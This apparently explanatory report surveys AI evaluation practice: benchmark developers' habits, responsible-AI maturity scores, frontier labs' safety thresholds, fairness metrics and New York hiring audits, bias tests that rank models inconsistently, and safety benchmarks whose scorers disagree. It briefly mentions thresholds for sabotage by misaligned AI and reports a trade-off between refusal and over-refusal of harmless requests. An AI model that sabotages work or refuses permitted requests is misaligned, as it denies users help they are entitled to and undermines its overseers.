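Public safety benchmarks could give companies a common test, but the people who build them don't necessarily use them at work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The developers named comparison across the industry as one of the intended uses of benchmarks. Yet those in industry described evaluating the safety of their own companies' systems through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks.

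They had practical reasons. Internal evaluations inform decisions about a particular product, and staff can revise them as users find new ways to misuse it. Public benchmarks become less useful over time because published prompts soon end up in AI developers' training data. One participant estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published, and he was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to update his but lost the incentive because he couldn't find out whether anyone was using it.

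Participants also disagreed about what to do when human raters disagree. A developer of a mental health benchmark found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and organised training sessions and several rounds of annotation to help them agree. Another participant thought such disagreement often reflected real differences between communities, which a good benchmark should capture. A company's choice between these approaches would determine whether it ended up with one definition of harm or several.

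Five interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and social media, and they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Their result fits an earlier interview study by Hardy and colleagues, which found that practitioners often supplemented public benchmarks with internal evaluations or abandoned the benchmarks.

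If the pattern is widespread, it creates a trade-off between tests tailored to each product and tests that allow comparison. Suppose one company tests its chatbot on complaints from teenagers, another tests its chatbot on requests from programmers, and both report that 2% of answers were unsafe. Each figure may be useful to the company that produced it, but a parent could not use them to choose between the chatbots. A common public test would allow the comparison, but it would be less specific to either product and easier to train for. Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs both kinds of test and ask companies to publish at least a high-level description of their internal methods.

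### What a maturity score measures

Consultants often summarise a company's practices in a maturity score. The survey by McKinsey and the AI Index used a four-point scale. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic practices for responsible AI. At level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 comprehensive practices are fully operational. The average in 2025 was 2.3, up from 2.0 in 2024. Asia-Pacific had the highest regional average, at 2.5, but the survey included no responses from China.

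The share of businesses without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge and training (59%, up from 51%), limited budgets or other resources (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Knowledge gaps may have risen because companies discover what they don't know once they try to carry out a policy. Companies also work from different documents. The EU's data protection law influenced 60% of organisations, ISO/IEC 42001 36%, NIST's framework 33% and the OECD principles 16%.

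A maturity score measures an organisation's processes, as its leaders describe them, and not how its AI systems behave. A start-up at level 1 might sell screening software with no gap, while a company at level 4, with trained staff, a written policy and a review board, might still release the software with the 7-point gap because its threshold was 10.

Better processes should still produce better systems on average, and many business leaders think they do. A quarter of respondents reported that responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident stayed at 8%, and the share that rated their incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

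Average maturity is an especially poor proxy for trustworthiness for a buyer concerned about discrimination. As it rose, the share of respondents who reported active efforts to reduce equity and fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%, while the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71% and the share working to reduce cybersecurity risks rose from 53% to 61%. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but companies may have built their new processes mainly around errors and security.

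### Safety frameworks at three frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have published more of their choices than most businesses, at least for catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The main element they share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new safeguards. These policies are therefore easier to compare than most companies' fairness reviews, but they do not address whether a chatbot discriminates or gives the right election date.

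METR's comparison uses versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies that both companies have since replaced. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

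The table compares that policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Handled outside the framework | Threshold |
| Other areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research and misalignment |
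| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

The difference between the two companies' policies on cyberattacks has already mattered. OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same hacking ability alone would not make a model cross any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic might still restrict such a model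 under its other policies, but someone who compared the two companies by counting crossed thresholds would misjudge which model was more dangerous.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic handle manipulation differently. According to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*, Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other measures, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for manipulation.

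Companies can set different thresholds for the same concern. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to know when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic's threshold can be met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement applies if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long to develop as in 2024, a pace that must be sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled because of AI would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but on speed alone it would fall short of OpenAI's Critical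 level. OpenAI's High level might well apply by then, so both policies could require action under different labels.

All three companies keep the final decision in-house. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient but only makes recommendations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors already create. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has redacted too much of its risk report for the public to assess it properly. At Google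 DeepMind, a designated internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that version's changes overall but calls its governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company had introduced them by November, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Companies may hold their safety cases to different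 standards, so if Google DeepMind and OpenAI both report an approved one, an outsider still needs to know what evidence each company required.

The policies also change quickly, so a comparison can be out of date within months. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after Astra came close to the Critical level.

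Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore relies on developers to make a strong argument for safety, and accepts that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until regulation provides for that, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily.

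## Fairness: competing definitions and audits that rank systems differently

An outside auditor judging whether a hiring tool is fair needs a measurable definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed many such definitions, and some conflict. Two tools can therefore swap places in a ranking when the auditor changes the definition, even if nobody has mishandled the data.

### Three definitions and two hiring tools

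Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Of these applicants, 60 from A and 30 from B are qualified. System X selects 48 people from A and 24 from B, all of them qualified. System Y selects 40 people from each group. All 40 from A are qualified, but only 30 of the 40 from B are.

Selection-rate parity, also known as statistical parity, requires a tool to select the same share of each group. Equal true-positive rates require the tool to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Predictive parity requires the people the tool selects to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. In the table, P stands for probability.

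| Definition | Formula | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | P(selected, given A) = P(selected, given B) | 48% and 24% | 40% and 40% |
| Equal true-positive rates | P(selected, given qualified and A) = P(selected, given qualified and B) | 80% and 80% | 67% and 100% |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified, given selected and A) = P(qualified, given selected and B) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 75% |

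The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 for X and 1.00 for Y, so Y is fairer by that measure. X is fairer by true-positive rates and predictive parity. Qualified applicants would also disagree about which tool is better, because their chance of selection is 80% with X in both groups, but with Y it is 67% in group A and 100% in group B.

Each definition has reasonable arguments for it. Selection-rate parity ignores qualifications, so a tool could meet it by choosing the best people from one group and random people from the other. The other two definitions are reliable only if someone has correctly judged who is qualified. If the employer demands a degree that the job doesn't need, and few people in group B could afford one, X will look fair only because the employer has already excluded good candidates from the count.

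### Why one tool cannot satisfy every definition

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. The proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

In the hiring example, p is the base rate, the share of the group who are qualified. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who are qualified. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people the tool selects. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people it rejects, so 1−FNR is the true-positive rate.

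The identity comes from writing the ratio of unqualified to qualified people selected in two ways. In a group of N applicants, the tool selects N × p × (1−FNR) qualified people and N × (1−p) × FPR unqualified ones, so the ratio is [(1−p) × FPR] / [p × (1−FNR)]. By the definition of PPV, the ratio is also (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity.

If two groups have different base rates but the same false-negative rate and the same PPV, and that PPV is below 1, then only the first factor in the identity, p/(1−p), differs between them, so their false-positive rates must differ. For example, a tool with a PPV of 80% and a false-negative rate of 20% in both groups would select 48 qualified and 12 unqualified people from A, and 24 qualified and 6 unqualified people from B. It would wrongly select 12 of the 40 unqualified applicants in A (30%) but only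 6 of the 70 in B (about 9%).

System X is an exception because its PPV is 1, which few real tools achieve. A PPV of 1 makes the middle factor zero, so the false-positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

The identity explains much of a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found that both claims were right. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates and equal PPV, the false-positive rate would be about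 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each group. It actually missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

The two sides cared about different errors, so further testing could not have settled that argument. A judge who reads a high-risk rating wants to know how often such ratings are right, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being rated high-risk anyway.

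### An attempt to measure disagreement between metrics

Chouldechova's result proves that certain metrics must conflict under certain conditions, but it doesn't show how much metrics disagree in general. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure this. For each pair of metrics, the index averages the difference in the values they give each group and the difference in how they rank the groups, weighting both equally. Zero means complete agreement, and the index has no fixed maximum.

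The data came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of named people. Two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, predicted whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Across a range of match thresholds, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 for FaceNet and from 1.05 to 0.99 for ArcFace. Alsayed interprets these results as substantial disagreement.

These results are weak evidence about fairness. The collection has no demographic labels, so the study grouped people by whether their names began with A–F, G–L, M–R or S–Z. It gives no confidence intervals. The measures in its example table agree on ranks, with the first group doing best and the last group worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Applied literally to that table, the published formula still gives an index of about 0.91, because it treats high accuracy paired with low error rates as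 a conflict. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers reduces the index to 0.02. The same problem may partly explain the high values reported for the two models.

In the study, as the matching threshold rose, the gap between groups in false positives shrank almost to zero while the gap in false negatives grew towards its maximum. A vendor could therefore make a face-recognition system look fair or unfair by choosing which gap to report.

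### What New York City requires auditors to compute

Lawmakers can settle the dispute over definitions by choosing one. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The city chose to compare selection rates. Chouldechova thought that definition was better suited to hiring, where the law may call for equal proportions, than to predicting reoffending. Selection rates are also easier to measure, because employers know whom they interviewed but rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

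The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's impact ratio as the share of that group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the most-selected group. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

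In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (about 48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (about 47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rule permits that for any group with less than 2% of the data. The summary would then have to justify the omission and still give the group's numbers.

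US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The screening software discussed earlier, which recommended 30% of men and 23% of women, has a ratio of 0.77. It would fail this test even though it passed one company's limit of a 10-percentage-point gap. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

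### What the New York audits leave out

A Local Law 144 audit would give System X a ratio of 0.50 and System Y a ratio of 1.00. The required calculations do not include qualifications, so the audit would not reveal that Y had rejected 20 qualified people from group A. It also could not show true-positive rates, predictive parity, false positives or false negatives. The calculations do not cover age or disability.

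The impact ratio also depends on who applies. If both groups had 60 qualified applicants, System X would select 48 people from each and its ratio would rise from 0.50 to 1.00 without any change to the software. Two vendors may therefore publish different ratios for tools that behave identically if their audits used different applicants.

For tools that give scores, the median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but everyone in the top tenth belongs to one group. The impact ratio would be 1.00, but an employer who interviewed only the top tenth would interview nobody from the other group.

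Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the most-selected group is the basis for comparison. The main reason was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as that basis. The choice can change the ratio. If a small group has a selection rate of 60% and the next highest rate is 50%, a third group at 45% has a ratio of 0.75 when the auditor counts the small group and 0.90 when the auditor ignores it.

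Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing details belonged to the group under examination, though they acknowledge that this is unlikely. If applicants with missing details were distributed like the known ones, the figure would be 28%, which is still too high for a reader to rely on a published ratio slightly above 0.8. Auditors can't fill the gap with software that guesses race from names, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection prohibits inferred data.

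Employers may also rely on audits that pool data from several companies, even if those companies hired for different kinds of jobs. When too little real data exists, auditors may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits complied with a standard formula but contained almost no information about the tool.

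### Ten bias tests on ten models

New York prescribes one formula, but researchers who look for bias in language models can choose from dozens of tests. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined whether these tests rank models in roughly the same order, as a buyer would hope.

The researchers rebuilt ten tests from their published designs and ran them on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. The tests all concerned gender bias about occupations. They had 268 items in total, with 12 to 40 per test, and covered 40 occupations. The researchers reached every model through the same service, set it to vary its answers as little as possible, and asked each question three times. Differences in access or settings therefore can't easily explain differences between the tests.

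The tests produce different kinds of raw results, such as sentiment scores and choices between candidates, so Guey and colleagues converted them to a common scale. Positive scores mean that a model favours men or follows the stereotype, and negative scores mean that it favours women. They estimated reliability by checking how similarly two halves of the same test ranked the models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

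| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes descriptions of people | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people with male or female names | 0.00 | None |
| Reference Letters | Writes recommendation letters | −0.04 | None |
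| BOLD | Writes open-ended text | −0.04 | None |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| BBQ | Answers questions that lack the necessary information | Not used | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares groups | Not used | 0.39, mostly from one outlier |

Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The exceptions were BBQ and BiasAsker, two widely cited tests on which most of the models now give neutral answers such as "unknown" or "equal" nearly every time.

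The count of eight is somewhat generous. Guey and colleagues decided whether a test detected bias by averaging the absolute values of the models' scores, which gives a result above zero even if the scores are pure noise. Five tests offer firmer evidence because their average had the same sign in at least 95% of random resamples of their items: Marked Personas, OpinionQA, WinoBias, Hiring and BiasLab.

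The eight tests' rankings of the nine models agreed no more than random rankings would. Kendall's W was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Random rankings would have an average W of 0.12 and would agree at least as much as these did 83% of the time. The comparison omits a tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4, because it refused to choose between job candidates on the basis of their names.

The two most reliable tests, WinoBias and Hiring, ranked 25 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models in opposite orders. On WinoBias, Mistral Large had the most biased score, 0.83, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.18. On Hiring, Qwen had the most biased score, −0.83, and Mistral scored 0.00.

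Part of this conflict depends on what "more biased" means. Guey and colleagues ranked models by how far their scores were from zero in either direction. If models are ranked instead by how strongly they favour men, 24 of the 36 pairs fall in the same order on WinoBias and Hiring, and W across all eight tests rises to 0.21 (p = 0.09). That is still not statistically significant, but it suggests that the tests may rank models slightly alike on how much they lean towards men, even though they don't on distance from neutral.

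### Why detection can succeed when ranking fails

A test can detect bias in AI models if their scores are clearly different from zero, but it can rank the models only if the differences between them are larger than the error in each score. On Marked Personas, nine of the ten models scored between 0.50 and 0.75, well above zero but mostly close together. On every test, differences between models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest came from differences between questions.

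The rankings may conflict because of noise, or because the tests measure different things, in which case the rankings would differ even if each test were perfectly reliable. To separate these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. If the problem was just that the leading models were too similar to rank, adding weaker ones should have made the rankings both more reliable and more alike.

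Reliability improved on some tests, rising from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between tests did not improve. For the six tests that covered all sixteen models, W was 0.13, and among the six weaker models alone it was 0.11 (p = 0.68). The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different constructs.

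Despite this control, noise could still explain much of the disagreement. The six tests did not include WinoBias and Hiring, the most reliable ones, and most of the six remained unreliable. Even if two tests measure exactly the same thing, reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 mean that one can expect a correlation of at most about 0.40 between them.

The direction of the scores is better evidence. Models tended to follow the male stereotype when they wrote freely or resolved a pronoun, but tended to favour women when they had to choose a candidate or take a position on mirrored statements. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such consistent averages in opposite directions. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination in obvious decisions, and this training has less effect on what models write by default.

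The researchers repeated the study for social class and age. For class, the contrast between formats was even stronger. Models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, while their descriptions of people still leaned mildly towards the stereotype. The rankings again did not agree (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). For age, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result covers only seven models and is not significant without the tests that barely distinguish between models. The contrast between formats also did not hold for age, since models favoured younger candidates in the Hiring test and leaned the other way in BiasLab.

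Buyers should therefore choose tests that match their intended use, rather than relying on the word "bias" in a test's name. Results from forced choices between candidates and results from free writing can't substitute for each other. A company that wants an AI system to shortlist applicants should give more weight to the forced choices, and one that wants it to draft job advertisements should look at the free writing.

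### Limits of the ten-test study

With nine models and eight tests, W had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant. Guey and colleagues therefore say they can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. The reliability estimates are also very uncertain. For Hiring, which had only 12 items, the 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

Nobody has yet checked the rebuilt tests against the originals on the same models. The scoring of Reference Letters and BOLD is a simplified version of the original method, so the published tests may not share their poor reliability. The researchers also created two of the ten tests themselves, BiasLab and Hiring, and these were the two that showed a clear tilt towards women. Removing BiasLab left the ranking result almost unchanged (W = 0.08). All the questions were in English, and none concerned race.

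Refusals also complicate rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 was left out of the ranking because it declined to pick an employee by name, though that is arguably the right response. Scoring a refusal as the least biased answer would reward a model for being unhelpful, while scoring it as neutral would treat the model's refusal policy as if it were a measurement of bias. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate next to the bias score.

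Longer tests would make each ranking steadier. The Spearman–Brown formula, t(1−r) / [r(1−t)], estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from r to a target t. For a target of 0.8, Marked Personas, with r = 0.392, would need to be about 6.2 times longer, or about 248 items instead of 40. BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32, and Hiring about 38 instead of 12. These figures are rough because the reliabilities are so uncertain. More items would not reconcile a test of free writing with a test of hiring decisions if the two measure different kinds of behaviour.

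## Safety benchmarks that disagree about which model is safer

Safety benchmarks for language models usually test whether a model helps with requests it should refuse, such as writing a phishing email. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and auditors use them to advise on deployment. Like the ten bias tests, which detected bias but produced different rankings, safety benchmarks can put the same models in different orders, even when their categories of harm come from the same kind of source.

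### From a prompt to a safety score

In a safety benchmark, the tester sends each prompt to the model and passes the answer to a scorer, usually a second language model with written instructions for judging answers. The scorer either labels the answer safe or unsafe, or gives it a grade that the tester converts to a label using a threshold. The model's unsafe rate is the share of its answers labelled unsafe.

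Often nobody can be sure which label is right. Suppose a user asks how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, and the model explains the general idea without giving instructions. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others call an answer unsafe only if it gives step-by-step detail. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most about borderline answers like this one.

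To measure the effect of such choices, they used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI providers' usage policies.

| Benchmark | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Average result with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An answer that raises ethical concern | 0.57 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A grade of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmful compliance | Grade of 2.5 |
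| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | An answer with specific harmful details | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A high grade for answering specifically and convincingly instead of refusing | 0.21 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 0.97 |

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

The unsafe rates of 0.20 and 0.97 could differ because one benchmark has more provocative prompts or a harsher scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated these explanations by pairing every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three modified to stop them refusing, and six popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers on a prompt set could not come from the models' answers.

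The ForbiddenQuestions result came mostly from its scorer. The same answers had an unsafe rate of 0.97 with that scorer, but about 0.45 with StrongREJECT's, 0.35 with HarmEval's, 0.29 with HEx-PHI's and 0.12 with JailbreakBench's.

There is no simple way to convert one scorer's results into another's. When each scorer was used with its own prompts, HarmEval looked much harsher than StrongREJECT (0.57 against 0.21), but StrongREJECT's scorer was harsher on the answers to ForbiddenQuestions (0.45 against 0.35).

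Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099 respectively. This result is only suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models and the prompts for the other five, and the difference was borderline in a one-sided test (p = 0.05). The experiment also treated each scorer as a package of judge model, instructions, scale and threshold, so it cannot show which part to fix first.

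JailbreakBench's scorer gave the steadiest results across prompt sets, probably because it requires specific harmful details. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer was steady too, but only because it labelled nearly everything unsafe.

### Half marks for unclear answers

Some scorers have a third label for answers that neither help nor clearly refuse, and testers commonly give these half a point. Suppose model A refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests and helps with the other 50, while model B refuses 20, helps with 10 and gives 70 unclear answers. With half points, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.55, so B looks slightly safer. B's score drops to 0.20 if the tester counts unclear answers as harmful and rises to 0.67 if the tester leaves them out.

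In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) examined this problem in 26 small models, of the kind that can run on phones and other low-powered devices, and compared two benchmarks in detail for 16 of them. On HarmBench, 55% of answers received the ambiguous label, and a model's best and worst ranks under different rules differed by an average of 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, which uses short and plainly dangerous requests, 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average difference was 0.75 places.

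Models that wrote less fluent or less relevant text gave unclear answers more often. A model could therefore earn half a point for gibberish and appear partly safe when it was only incompetent. This problem is probably much smaller for leading models, since Shaik and colleagues found far fewer ambiguous labels among larger models on another benchmark, AirBench.

### Rankings that hold and rankings that don't

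A harsh scorer would barely affect comparisons if it raised every model's unsafe rate equally, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each combination. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between the models. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two of the models modified to stop refusing always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, a finance model from WiroAI moved by nine places depending on the combination, and a medical model, Meditron3, moved by six.

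The rankings were least stable among models of middling safety, where buyers are more likely to need help choosing. Few people need a benchmark to learn that a model with its refusals removed is unsafe.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell assessed this by checking for convergent validity (the fraud sections of two benchmarks should rank models similarly) and discriminant validity (those sections should agree with each other more than either does with, say, the malware section of its own benchmark). Otherwise, the rankings may depend more on who built the test than on the harm it covers.

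| Harm category | Correlation with the same category in other benchmarks | Correlation with other categories in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
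| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. The pass mark makes the results look more clear-cut than they are, since physical harm passes and malware fails even though the benchmarks agree almost equally well on both. Agreement drops sharply for hate, political campaigning and privacy, where a model's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. Reasonable people also disagree about where discussion of these subjects ends and harmful help begins.

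Even the high correlations may make the benchmarks look more consistent than they are. The 13 models ranged from cautious chat models to ones that rarely refuse, and benchmarks are more likely to rank models similarly when the differences are that large. Rankings would probably match less closely for a buyer's shortlist of similar models.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In the largest study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of safety and capability, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias, privacy or reasoning. They dropped four that could no longer separate good models from average ones and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. For every pair among the remaining 48, they calculated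 how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. Many correlations between benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. This gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so older models do not explain it.

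Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so both kinds may be measuring general ability. That makes capability benchmarks a poor template for safety benchmarks.

Among the safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) had the clearest relationship. Higher scores meant better behaviour on both, and their average correlation was −0.42, so models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. This can happen even when both tests are sound, and a buyer who cares about both errors will learn little from an average of the two scores.

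In some cases the form of a test mattered more than its subject. Desai and colleagues compared how strongly benchmarks agreed when they shared a concept and when they shared an answer format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Among bias benchmarks, the gender and race scores from one benchmark agreed far better than the gender scores from two different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 in the average correlation. If all these benchmarks measured "gender bias" as a single property, the gender scores should have agreed better.

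### When a bias test measures reasoning

BBQ, one of the ten bias tests, consists of multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of people. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The description doesn't include the answer, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

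Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). When they applied the same check to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, it clearly correlated most strongly with benchmarks in its own category, so the method does not classify every safety test as a capability test.

The finding matters because developers report BBQ accuracy when they release models. Of the 11 recent releases that Desai and colleagues list, three included it, and it was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model could score higher by reasoning better, without being any less prejudiced.

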